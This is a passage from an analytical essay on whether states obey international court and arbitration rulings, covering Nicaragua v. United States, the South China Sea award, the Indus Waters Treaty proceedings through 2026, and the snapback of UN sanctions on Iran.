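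Libya left within four months of the judgment, while Nigeria took nearly six years. Libya had agreed to submit this particular dispute, had already lost a war over the region, and was under UN sanctions for other reasons. Nigeria had a much better chance of keeping the territory it held, so its withdrawal is stronger evidence that a judgment can change what a state does. But the handover also needed a separate agreement, years of UN mediation and the attention of Western governments, from which Nigeria had been seeking debt relief, so it doesn't show that a judgment is enough by itself.

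### The United States and China refuse

In April 1984 Nicaragua's left-wing government sued the United States for supporting the Contras, a rebel army, and for mining Nicaraguan ports. Three days earlier, Secretary of State George Shultz had announced that the United States' consent to the Court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes about Central America. The Court rejected this exclusion because the United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before ending its consent.

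The United States then left the case before the hearings on the merits and withdrew its declaration entirely. It had argued, among other things, that a court was poorly suited to judge an armed conflict still under way. That concern is reasonable when much of the evidence is secret, but accepting the argument would also exclude many of the disputes where a peaceful procedure would be most useful.

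In June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had violated international law and owed Nicaragua compensation. The US government ignored the ruling, and Congress approved $100 million for the Contras that year. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council in October to call for compliance, 11 of the 15 members voted in favour and the United States vetoed the resolution. A new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to Washington, dropped the claim in 1991.

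The South China Sea case went to a different tribunal, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. States that join the convention accept arbitration if they choose no other procedure, but they may exclude certain subjects. In 2006 China excluded disputes over sea boundaries, historic title and military activities.

The Philippines began its case in January 2013, less than a year after China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a rich fishing ground off the Philippine coast. It asked what rights over the surrounding sea any owner of the disputed islands and reefs could claim, without asking who owned them. China replied that the dispute was really about sovereignty and boundaries, and refused to take part, a tactic lawyers call non-participation. India has since used the same tactic against Pakistan.

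China could not stop the case by refusing to take part. Under the convention, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a permanent court, appoints any arbitrators the parties do not appoint. If one side stays away, the arbitrators may proceed, but they must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claims are well founded. By staying away, China gave up its choice of one of the five arbitrators. The arbitrators still treated a position paper it published in 2014 as an objection to jurisdiction.

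On 12 July 2016 the arbitrators ruled for the Philippines on most points. They found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources inside its "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the sea, and that none of the Spratly Islands could give its owner a 200-nautical-mile economic zone. They also found that China had unlawfully prevented Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal. They declined to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal, where the Philippines keeps marines on a grounded ship, because it involved military activities.

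The award is binding under the convention, but the convention assigns no one to enforce it. Article 94 of the UN Charter, which lets a state ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment, applies only to judgments of the ICJ.

### The South China Sea since the award

Rodrigo Duterte, who became president of the Philippines two weeks before the award, played it down while he sought Chinese loans and investment. In October 2016 China let Filipino fishermen back into the waters around Scarborough Shoal, though their access was not secure. The Philippines may have gained this partly by not pressing the award. If so, the award had some bargaining value even against a state that denied its validity. But Duterte was also offering a friendlier foreign policy, so it is hard to credit the award alone.

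His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., has invoked the award more openly, publicised confrontations at sea and given American forces access to more bases. In June 2024 Chinese coast guard crews blocked and boarded Philippine navy boats on their way to Second Thomas Shoal. The next month the two governments negotiated a provisional arrangement for supplying the outpost, without settling who was right. In 2025 China announced a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal. A photograph in Europa Press' *El laudo internacional sobre el mar de la China Meridional* (2026) shows the Chinese coast guard still watching Philippine vessels there in February 2026.

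On the award's tenth anniversary, China's ambassador in Manila called it "thoroughly illegal" (Chen (2026), in *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary*). China still claims almost all of the sea. The Philippines has turned towards military deterrence, which officials and analysts think can now make China "at least hesitate" (Robles (2026), in *Against the odds*).

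The award's clearest effect has been on other governments. Gomez (2026), in *Philippines commemorates 2016 South China Sea ruling rejected by Beijing*, reports that the United States and other allies use it as a rallying call and that Washington repeatedly urges China to comply. If the award brings the Philippines more outside support, the country can expect a better outcome when talks fail, even though China won't obey the award. The size of this effect is uncertain because the United States promised in 1951 to defend the Philippines and has its own reasons to oppose Chinese control of the sea.

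### Why a losing state might obey

Law professors Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams argued in 2004 that a ruling can work without a penalty because it gives both sides one outcome to coordinate on, which game theorists call a focal point. Suppose A and B both claim land worth 10. If both insist, they fight and each loses 5. If both give way, they share the land. In the payoffs below, A's comes first.

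| | B insists | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | −5, −5 | 10, 0 |
| A gives way | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

Each state would rather give way than fight, but would most like the other to give way. Without a signal of which state will give way, one equilibrium is for each to insist half the time. They then fight in a quarter of cases, and each has an average payoff of 2.5.

Now a court awards the land to B. If A expects B to insist, A does better by giving way and getting 0 than by insisting and getting −5. If B expects A to give way, B insists, so nobody has to punish A. Before the ruling, two states with equal chances of winning would each expect 5 from going to court, twice what they expect without a court.

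The result depends on A wanting to avoid a fight. If A would gain 2 from fighting instead of losing 5, it does better by insisting whatever B does, and the ruling changes nothing. This fits Libya's compliance, since Libya had recently fought and lost, and it fits American and Chinese defiance. It fits Nigeria's compliance less well, because Nigeria was much stronger than Cameroon and already held the land, and Cameroon could not have forced it out.

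A leader may want to end a territorial dispute but fear a political backlash at home for conceding land. Allee and Huth (2006) argue in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* that such a leader can blame a court for a concession that voters or the army would resent if it came out of negotiations. They therefore expect leaders who face a strong domestic backlash to prefer a court to bilateral talks. Governments settled dozens of territorial disputes through courts or arbitrators in the twentieth century, according to *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006).

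This account explains why a government might choose to go to court over land it is prepared to lose, but it explains less about a government that another state takes to court. Nigeria's president could cite the judgment when the Senate objected, but Nigeria had fought the case and had not been looking for an excuse to concede. Such an excuse is also of no use to a leader who does not want to concede, as in the United States in 1986 and China in 2016.

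Other scholars, including Guzman, emphasise reputation. When the facts or the law are unclear, a violator can deny that it has broken a promise. A ruling makes the violation easier for other governments to recognise, and they may then refuse to make new agreements with the violator or demand more safeguards in them. Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, add that rulings can help domestic groups that want the government to comply.

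However, a bad reputation in one area doesn't necessarily spread to others. A state that disobeys a ruling on territory may still be a reliable trading partner, and other governments may have little choice but to deal with a great power. States can also protect their reputations by leaving the court's jurisdiction. The Court told the United States to prevent the executions of a Paraguayan in 1998 and a German in 1999 while it considered whether American police had denied them access to their consulates, but American states executed both men. The United States then lost a similar case to Mexico, and in 2005 it withdrew from the protocol that had allowed these suits.

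### What the compliance rates count

Published compliance rates for the Court range from 40 percent to nearly perfect, mostly because researchers count different things. Posner and Yoo used Ginsburg and McAdams's data on 92 disputes from 1947 to 2003, sorted by how the Court got jurisdiction.

| Source of jurisdiction | Complied | Did not comply | No compliance coded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
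| Special agreement | 12 | 2 | 1 | 85.7% |
| Treaty clause | 9 | 6 | 32 | 60% |
| Standing declaration | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40% |

The rates leave out the 53 disputes in the fourth column. The 40 percent rate is based on only ten disputes, so it would have been 60 percent if two more losing states had complied. Posner and Yoo give an overall average of 61.9 percent, which is the mean of the three rates. Pooling the disputes gives compliance in 25 out of 39, or 64 percent.

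An earlier study by Jonathan Charney (1987) found that states had refused to take part or to comply in 10 of 28 cases. This is a broader measure of defiance than noncompliance alone, because a state that boycotts a case may still win it or obey the judgment. Colter Paulson examined 14 later judgments and found full compliance with nine and partial compliance with five. Three of the five states that had signed special agreements complied only in part, the opposite of what the table would suggest.

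Llamzon also studied judgments after the Nicaragua case, focusing on those in which the winner alleged disobedience. He concluded that states had substantially obeyed almost all of them and that the source of jurisdiction was a poor predictor of whether they obeyed. Judge Shigeru Oda, who sat on the Court from 1976 to 2003, had however expected that states sued against their will would usually object and then disobey.

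Whether a state counts as compliant depends partly on how long a researcher waits and how generously they treat delay. Nigeria would have counted as non-compliant in 2005 but compliant in 2008. Jones (2014), in *Why Comply*, does not count a state as non-compliant if it makes genuine efforts but has trouble carrying out the judgment. This seems fair for a remote border that surveyors have to mark, but a government can also use practical problems as an excuse.

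The Court's record is much better in the later studies than the 40 percent figure implies. But these studies have the same selection problem as the trade studies, since governments may keep the Court from hearing the disputes they most want to win. They also cover final judgments, so they do not contradict the poor record of recent interim measures.

### Whether judges should depend on the states before them

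Posner and Yoo used figures like these to argue, controversially, that tribunals work better when judges depend on the states in the dispute. Two governments that pick an arbitrator for one case can refuse to use that person again, so the arbitrator has a reason to find an outcome both can accept. Permanent judges with fixed terms have less reason to do so and may pursue their own ideals or the interests of other states. States also cannot easily overrule them.

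The study scored tribunals from 0 to 5, with one point each for compulsory jurisdiction, permanence, fixed terms for judges, the possibility of a panel with no judge from a disputing state, and a right for other states to intervene. Arbitration and the GATT both scored 0, although they had done fairly well. The ICJ scored 4 in cases that relied on standing declarations, which were the cases where its compliance rate was worst.

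Missing data weaken the evidence for arbitration. In a collection of 467 arbitrations from 1794 to 1989, states complied in 206 of the 220 cases with information on compliance, or 94 percent. If states did not comply in any of the other 247, the rate would be 44 percent. Posner and Yoo acknowledge this and offer a more modest version of their thesis, that nobody has shown independent tribunals to be more effective.

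Helfer and Slaughter replied that the sample was biased. It omitted at least fifteen other international courts, most of them independent. It also included three independent courts that worked well (the WTO's Appellate Body and two European courts), but Posner and Yoo explained them away by arguing that the European courts belonged to a political community with no equivalent elsewhere and that the WTO had not clearly improved on the GATT.

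Helfer and Slaughter also objected to equating compliance with effectiveness. If a treaty requires only what governments already do, they will obey every ruling without the court having changed anything. A demanding treaty may change behaviour a great deal even if governments disobey many rulings.

Helfer and Slaughter's own theory is that states create independent courts to make their promises believable. If a government can put pressure on the judges once a dispute begins, its partners will trust its promise less from the start. Governments then limit the judges in other ways, through appointments, public criticism and threats to rewrite the rules or leave, which Helfer and Slaughter call "constrained independence". They accept that arbitration can work well between two states, but think independent courts are most useful when many states have made promises to each other.

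The fate of the Appellate Body gives some support to both sides. It received the maximum score of 5 for independence, and the United States shut it down, much as Posner and Yoo would have feared. Yet dozens of other members joined the substitute appeal system, which suggests they still valued judges whom the loser couldn't choose or refuse.

One of Posner and Yoo's success stories, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, can also be explained more simply by the money set aside to pay its awards. The tribunal was set up after the 1979–81 hostage crisis and has resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims, awarding Americans more than $2 billion. Each government appointed three of its nine judges, and those six chose the other three. But as Helfer and Slaughter point out, the United States had moved some of Iran's frozen assets into an account at a foreign bank to pay the awards, so American winners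 could collect whether or not Iran liked the judges.

The ICJ figures are also weak evidence about judicial independence, because essentially the same judges, with the same nine-year terms, hear cases from all three sources of jurisdiction. The sources differ in whether the respondent agreed to the particular case. A court that required such agreement every time might achieve excellent compliance, but Cameroon could not have sued Nigeria in that court without Nigeria's permission.

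## The Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several wars since 1947, and both have nuclear weapons. They also share the Indus river system. Most of Pakistan's farming depends on it, and India controls the upper reaches of several of its rivers. In April 1948, within a year of independence, Indian officials shut off canals that watered Pakistani fields and kept them shut for about a month. The World Bank mediated through most of the 1950s, and the two governments signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960.

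The treaty gives India the three eastern rivers (the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej) and Pakistan the three western ones (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab), which carry about four-fifths of the water. India may still use the western rivers in limited ways before they reach Pakistan, including by building run-of-river plants, which generate electricity from a river's flow and store very little water.

The treaty limits how much water such a plant can store and how low its gates and power intakes can be. With a lot of storage or low gates, India could hold water back in the sowing season or release a flood. Most disputes that have gone beyond talks concern these limits.

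### A three-step ladder

| The treaty's term | Who deals with it | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The Permanent Indus Commission, with one commissioner from each country | Either commissioner raises it |
| Difference | A neutral expert, who must be an engineer | Either commissioner asks, if the subject is on a list of 23 technical matters |
| Dispute | A court of arbitration with seven members | Either government asks, once it thinks negotiations are failing |

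The treaty is designed so that neither side can stall by refusing to appoint anyone. If the governments can't agree on an expert, the World Bank picks one. Each government names two members of the court, and if they can't agree on the other three, they draw lots to decide who chooses them, from a list that includes the UN Secretary-General, the World Bank's president, the Chief Justice of the United States and the head of Imperial College London. The Bank has no say in how the expert or the court decides. Those decisions bind both countries, but the treaty sets no penalty for disobeying them.

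No dispute escalated in the treaty's first 45 years, according to SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty*. In 1978, for example, the two governments settled an argument over India's Salal dam by direct agreement.

### Baglihar and Kishenganga

In 2005 Pakistan asked the World Bank to appoint an expert on the Baglihar dam, which India was building on the Chenab. The Bank chose a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, who ruled in February 2007. Pakistan objected to the gates on the dam's spillway, which lets floodwater past, and argued that India could store only about 6 million cubic metres of water instead of the planned 37.5 million. Lafitte allowed the gates and cut the storage to 32.56 million. He also told India to raise the power intakes by 3 metres and lower the top of the dam by 1.5 metres. India won most of the argument, but both governments declared victory and accepted the result.

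Pakistan took the next case to a court of arbitration in 2010. India's Kishenganga plant diverts water from one tributary of the Jhelum through a tunnel to another, which leaves less for a Pakistani power plant downstream. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Kishenganga Arbitration and Viability of International Arbitration* (2015) describes the two main issues as whether India could divert the river and whether it could clear silt by "drawdown flushing", which means nearly emptying the reservoir.

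India took part and named two of the seven arbitrators. In September 2011 the court told India to stop permanent works on the riverbed that might prevent the river from returning to its natural channel, but let it continue the tunnel at its own risk. The treaty allows such interim measures when they are "necessary". The court held that this requires neither urgency nor irreparable injury, which are the tests the International Court of Justice uses (*Award in the Arbitration regarding the Indus Waters Kishenganga*).

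In February 2013 the court allowed the diversion but banned drawdown flushing at Kishenganga and at future plants. That December it required India to leave at least 9 cubic metres of water per second in the river. India accepted the award and finished the plant in 2018.

Both cases went well, though neither required India to give up a project it cared about. The flushing ban is better evidence that the procedure could constrain the stronger state, because it made silt harder to manage at every plant India built afterwards. Lafitte had approved drawdown flushing at Baglihar and the court then forbade it elsewhere, so India had reason to prefer that engineers decide future disputes, while Pakistan had reason to prefer judges.

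### Two procedures for the same dams

The next dispute concerned the storage, gates and intakes at Kishenganga and Ratle, a large plant India planned on the Chenab. Pakistan asked for a neutral expert in 2015, withdrew that request, and on 19 August 2016 asked for a court of arbitration. On 4 October India asked for a neutral expert on essentially the same questions, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025).

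India had a reasonable argument that the expert had to go first. Plant design is on the list of technical matters, and a listed difference normally becomes a dispute only if the expert says it should. SCC Online adds that the expert's decision binds any later court, which would make little sense if the court could go first. Pakistan answered that listed matters go to an expert only when a commissioner asks for one. The treaty blocks arbitration only while an expert is dealing with the matter, and no expert was doing so in August 2016.

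The treaty does not say who should choose between these readings before either body exists. In December 2016 the World Bank paused both requests to avoid contradictory rulings, although no clause provides for a pause. The pause lasted more than five years and benefited India, which completed Kishenganga in the meantime.

The Bank lifted the pause on both requests in 2022. It appointed Michel Lino, a dam engineer, as neutral expert in October, and the court was in place by January 2023. India argued its case before Lino but boycotted the court and did not appoint its two arbitrators. The treaty lets the court work with five members, so the boycott did not stop it.

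In July 2023 the court rejected all of India's objections and ruled that it could hear the matter (Pratap 2026, *The Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration between India and Pakistan*). Lino ruled in January 2025 that he could decide the points India had put to him. The court has mostly interpreted the treaty's general rules, while Lino applies them to the two plants. According to Pratap, the court regards each body's decisions as binding within its own domain. This arrangement has avoided open contradictions so far, but there is no higher body to settle one if it arises.

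### Suspending the treaty to escape its procedure

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. The two countries fought for four days in May, and India kept the treaty in abeyance after the ceasefire.

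In 2023 and 2024, India had already formally asked Pakistan to renegotiate the treaty. The treaty has no withdrawal clause and stays in force until both governments agree to replace it, so India could not leave by giving notice. Holding the treaty in abeyance gave India much of what withdrawal would have. It also left Pakistan worse off without a new deal, much as the United States and the European Community did to developing countries when they left the old GATT.

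India then asked Lino to pause the proceedings, even though it had started them. He refused in June 2025. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026), a pause would have let one party decide alone when the case stopped and resumed. India withdrew, and Lino held his next meeting in Vienna that November with only Pakistan present.

Ten days later, the court agreed with Lino that India's announcement did not affect the court's power to hear the case. India had lost a similar argument before. In 1971 it banned Pakistani aircraft from its airspace after a hijacking, and when Pakistan complained to the UN's aviation body, India argued that it had suspended the relevant treaties. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1972 that a state can't escape a treaty's disputes clause just by declaring the treaty suspended, since the clause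 may be needed to decide whether the suspension is lawful. Otherwise, a state could avoid the procedure whenever it expected to lose.

The court continued its proceedings without India. In August 2025 it ruled on how low India may place gates and intakes. India's designs must follow the treaty's limits rather than what engineers would consider "ideal" or "best practices", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* (2025). In May 2026 a further award covered how to calculate the maximum storage at a plant. India called that award null and void (Scroll's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026)).

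### The award of 31 August 2026

In March 2026 Pakistan asked the court for two things: a ruling on whether the treaty was still in force, and an order limiting construction at Ratle. The court heard the case over three days in April. India did not reply to the invitation to attend, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). (News reports often credit the ruling to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body in The Hague that only provides the secretariat.)

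On 31 August the five members unanimously held that the treaty remained fully in force. India had filed no arguments, so they reconstructed its case from official letters and public statements. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) gives the fullest account of their reasoning.

| India's ground | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Its sovereignty entitles it to suspend the treaty | No rule lets a state suspend a treaty because it is sovereign |
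| Pakistan refused to renegotiate | The treaty imposes no duty to negotiate changes, and Pakistan's letters showed some willingness to discuss them |
| Pakistan obstructed Indian plants with objections and lawsuits | The treaty gives Pakistan the right to object and to use the disputes procedure |
| Pakistan sponsors terrorism | Even if true, this would not breach a treaty that covers only the use of the rivers, and it has not stopped India from building plants |
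| Circumstances have changed since 1960, including population, energy needs, dam technology, terrorism and the climate | The changes were foreseeable, were not central to the original consent, or did not radically alter India's obligations |

The answer on terrorism will seem narrow to many Indians. Few governments would want to keep cooperating over water with a neighbour they believe is arming their attackers. But if such a grievance were enough to set the treaty aside, the treaty would lapse in the crises when Pakistan needs it most. The court pointed out that it had stayed in force through several earlier armed conflicts.

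India never made what was probably its best argument to the court, that holding the treaty in abeyance was a countermeasure against the terrorism it blames on Pakistan. A countermeasure may suspend obligations unrelated to the ones the other state broke. The court considered this argument anyway and rejected it, because the suspension would conflict with India's human rights obligations, make it hard to resume performance later, and disable the procedure for settling disputes. The last reason matters for other treaties too, because it means that a state can't suspend the disputes procedure to punish the other side.

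India rejected the award the same day. Its foreign ministry said that the World Bank had set up the court "in patent breach" of the treaty, that the court had no authority over India's sovereign decisions, and that the treaty remained in abeyance. India's objection to how the court was set up is more serious than its objection to the court's reasoning, because there was a real dispute over whether the expert came first. The unanimous vote would also have counted for a little more if India had filled its seats. But India chose to leave them empty, and Pakistan did not appoint the court's three neutral members.

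### Concrete at Ratle

The interim order restricts work only at Ratle. CNA's *Tribunal says India cannot withdraw from water treaty with Pakistan* (2026) reported limits on two projects, apparently because the wider case also covers Kishenganga. Kishenganga has been running since 2018, so there would be little construction left there to restrict.

The court granted three of Pakistan's five requests, with changes. India may not pour concrete above set levels on the dam wall or the power intake until 90 days after Lino's final decision. It must also tell the court, Lino and Pakistan about any change to its construction schedule. Ahmed and Saaliq (2026) report in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* that Lino should decide in July 2027, so the limits on concrete would run until about October that year.

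India can win much of the dispute by finishing the dam before anyone rules on it. Suppose India's preferred design is worth 20 more to India than one that complies with the treaty, but leaves Pakistan 30 worse off. Before construction, switching to the compliant design would cost India 20 and save Pakistan 30, so it is worthwhile overall. If rebuilding a finished wall costs another 60, switching would cost India 80 and still save Pakistan only 30. Even a mediator with no bias towards India would then leave the dam alone and discuss compensation.

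The schedule that India gave Lino in February 2025 made this a real possibility, since work on the spillway and intakes was to start at the end of 2025 and finish in the second half of 2027. Pakistan asked Lino to seek a promise from India to delay pouring some of the concrete. India replied that he had no power to order anything like interim measures, and in April 2025 he agreed that he could not ask for a pause. But he warned that his decision might require India to alter concrete it had already poured.

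The Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 22* (2026) explains that only a court of arbitration can order interim measures, even when the need for them arises in an expert's proceedings. So India had accepted the expert, who couldn't stop construction, and was calling the court illegal. India may sincerely believe that the expert comes first, but its position also let the work continue.

It is hard to tell whether construction has followed the order. India never gave Lino the updated schedule he asked for in April 2025, so outsiders have little to check the work against. India rejected the award, which gives no reason to expect it to comply. Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) reports that India's terms on the Indus were unchanged in October 2026.

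Slow progress at the site would not prove much either, because engineering trouble could explain a low dam wall in 2027 just as well as the order could. In late 2025 Pakistan cited Indian press reports that work had sped up after the abeyance. Lino found the reports vague and partly contradictory, since they also said that the project was behind schedule and that the construction company might pull out.

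### What Pakistan gained without Indian compliance

Pakistan got its rulings even though India stayed away, because outsiders could make the necessary appointments and India could not stop the proceedings. Pakistan now has a detailed interpretation of the design rules, which it has already submitted to Lino, and a judgment that any government can cite when India describes the treaty as suspended. If India builds above the limits at Ratle, Lino may find the design unlawful, and India has been warned about the cost of changing it. This may make the project somewhat riskier for lenders and contractors, although there is no clear sign yet that it has.

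The rulings have not restored cooperation. *Hague court upends India's IWT move* (Bhutta, 2026) reports that India is still not sharing the water data that the treaty requires. When floods threatened in August 2025, India sent its warning through diplomats instead of through the commission.

For now, geography and engineering protect Pakistan more than the rulings do. India has too little storage on the western rivers to hold back their summer flow for long, and building more would take years. But each new dam would reduce that protection, which gives Pakistan something like the motive for preventive war that Fearon described. In April 2025 Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war.

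India will find it harder to dismiss Lino's decision than the court's awards. India itself asked for a neutral expert, so it can't call his appointment illegal. In December 2024 it told him it was "fully aware" of the "binding effect of a final decision". If he rules against the Ratle design, India's only ground for ignoring him will be the abeyance, which the court has already found to have no legal effect.

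## The Iran nuclear deal and the automatic return of sanctions

The Indus treaty has no penalty for ignoring its judges. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other states had a severe penalty, but no judge to decide whether Iran had broken it. Under a procedure diplomats call snapback, any of the six that thought Iran was breaking the deal could complain to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

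The Council had imposed those sanctions between 2006 and 2010, after Iran refused to halt parts of its nuclear programme and to cooperate fully with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit the programme in exchange for sanctions relief. For example, Iran could enrich uranium to only 3.67 percent purity, while weapons need about 90 percent. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a political agreement rather than a treaty. Its terms on UN sanctions got their legal force from *Resolution 2231* (2015), which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously six days after the deal.

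### Sixty-five days from complaint to sanctions

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal set out the steps.

| Step | Time limit | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission, on which all the participants sit | 15 days | Either side can take the complaint further |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once | 15 days | The board gives an opinion that binds nobody |
| Joint Commission again, to consider the board's opinion | 5 days | A complainant that is still dissatisfied can notify the Security Council |
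| Security Council | 30 days | Sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted |

The commission and the ministers can extend their deadlines if everyone agrees. Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back* points out that the deal doesn't limit the number or length of these extensions. But a complainant that wants a quick outcome can refuse to extend.

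The complainant also decides whether the talks have failed and whether the breach counts as "significant non-performance", a phrase the deal doesn't define. Iran could start the same process against the other participants, but it had no sanctions to restore. Its remedy was to stop keeping its own promises, and it put on record in 2015 that it would do so if sanctions came back.

Once the Council receives a notice, its members have ten days to propose a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If none does, the Council's president must propose one. The complainant can stop the process at any time by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue, so the 30 days also give the parties a last chance to bargain.

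### How a veto came to restore sanctions

A Security Council resolution needs at least nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. If the Council had lifted the sanctions outright in 2015, it would have needed a new resolution to bring them back, and Russia or China could have vetoed it. Iran could then have kept the sanctions relief and resumed its programme. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it might well have prevented any deal.

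Resolution 2231 reversed the voting default by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The sanctions therefore return if the United States, Britain or France casts a veto, or if fewer than nine members vote to keep them lifted. A Russian veto would also bring them back. The WTO's reverse consensus rests on the same idea, but snapback does not protect every complainant. Germany could start the process, but it has no permanent seat on the Council, so it would need either a permanent member's veto or seven members to withhold their votes.

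### Why Russia and China agreed

Russia and China gave up less than it seems, even though they can normally veto any sanctions they dislike. In 2015 the sanctions on Iran were already in force and had no end date. Lifting them took a resolution, which any of the three Western permanent members could veto. So Russia and China could choose only between relief that the West could withdraw and no relief at all.

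The resolution also limited what Russia and China conceded. Snapback could restore only six old resolutions, none of which they had vetoed, and they could still veto any new sanctions. The clause was due to lapse after ten years, on 18 October 2025. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed with Iran, which gave Russian and Chinese firms some protection, but only if the contracts were consistent with the old sanctions. Under the resolution, the deal sets no precedent for other states.

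Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, gave a simpler reason in October 2025. He said that Iranian and American negotiators had worked out the clause between themselves and that Russia had no grounds to object once Iran accepted it. By then he was denying that the sanctions had returned, so he had a motive to play down Russia's part.

### What the American withdrawal did to the threat

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions, which also kept many foreign companies from trading with Iran. The deal had no penalty for leaving or for restoring sanctions. Iran waited about a year and then began to exceed the deal's limits one after another. It calls these steps "remedial measures", while the European governments call them breaches.

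Suppose sanctions relief is worth 40 a year to Iran and enriching uranium beyond the deal's limits is worth 20. If nobody could withdraw the relief, Iran would exceed the limits and get 60. With a snapback that every state carries out, Iran gets 40 if it keeps to the limits and 20 if it doesn't, so it keeps to them. Now suppose the American withdrawal cuts the relief to 10. Iran then gets 10 by complying and 20 by exceeding the limits, even if all UN sanctions return, so it exceeds them. Snapback can take away only the relief Iran still has, and after 2018 Iran had much less.

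The figures are invented, and they leave out the value Iran might place on good relations with Europe or on avoiding an attack. But they help explain why Iran kept enriching uranium for years while three governments had a legal right to restore sanctions.

### The American attempt in 2020

The United States then tried to use snapback itself. A UN arms embargo on Iran was due to end in October 2020, and on 14 August the Council voted on an American proposal to extend it indefinitely. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and the other eleven members abstained, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020).

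Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered a letter accusing Iran of non-compliance and claimed that it started the 30-day clock. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members wrote to its president, then Indonesia, to object that a state that had left the deal could not use the procedure. They included Britain and France, although both shared the American concern about Iran's programme. Djani (2020), in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Indonesia*, wrote that the American letter was not a notification under the resolution, so nothing that followed from it would have legal effect.

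The American case was stronger than this vote count suggests. Resolution 2231 lets any "JCPOA participant State" complain, and its tenth paragraph lists the United States among the participants. Nobody had amended that list. The counterargument is that "participant" means a state that takes part in the deal, and that the United States could hardly drop all its obligations and keep its one means of punishing Iran. The drafters could have prevented this dispute with a sentence on what happens when a participant leaves.

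On 25 August Djani told the Council that he could take no further action because its members did not agree. This was an odd reason, since snapback was designed to work without agreement. Niger, which took the presidency in September, kept to his decision (The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020)). The United States announced that month that the sanctions had returned. Almost no other state applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

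### From the strikes of June 2025 to the European trigger

Talks to revive the deal collapsed in 2022. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its duty to account for its nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026)), and the United States bombed them later that month. Iran, which had been in talks with the United States until then, responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors have not been able to visit the bombed sites since.

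Britain, France and Germany (the E3) triggered snapback on 28 August, eleven weeks after states had used force against Iran's programme. Part of their complaint was that inspectors had lost access, which was partly a result of the attacks. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) accused them of rewarding the violator and punishing the victim. But the E3's main evidence predated the attacks. Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit, and had enriched several hundred kilograms of it to 60 percent, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025).

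The date depended largely on two deadlines. The clause was to lapse on 18 October, so the 30-day process had to start by mid-September. Russia would also take over the Council's presidency in October, and the E3 wanted to finish before then. Under the text, Russia could not have blocked the sanctions by refusing to hold a vote, because they return unless the Council adopts a resolution to keep them lifted. But a refusal would have given Iran's allies another reason to call the process void, as in 2020.

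An expiring threat also puts pressure on the state that holds it. The E3 tried to relieve that pressure in July by offering to extend the clause once. In return, Iran had to resume direct talks with the United States, cooperate with inspectors again and address its stockpile of highly enriched uranium. The offer stayed open during the 30 days. On 9 September Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites, but France said Iran had still not taken the necessary concrete steps. Iran was unwilling to talk to the United States on those terms, three months after American bombs had hit its nuclear sites. It may also have thought that UN sanctions would add little to the American ones.

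On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. South Korea proposed it because the procedure required the Council's president to do so, and then abstained. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later the Council rejected, by the same count, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months. In the European view, the sanctions came back at midnight Greenwich time at the end of 27 September.

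The drafters meant snapback to work even if only one permanent member wanted it, but both attempts to use it ended as the majority of the Council wished. Thirteen members rejected the American notice and the Council president did not act on it, while most members accepted the European notice and the president followed the timetable. No complainant with undisputed standing has yet faced a hostile majority.

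### Whether the European notice was valid

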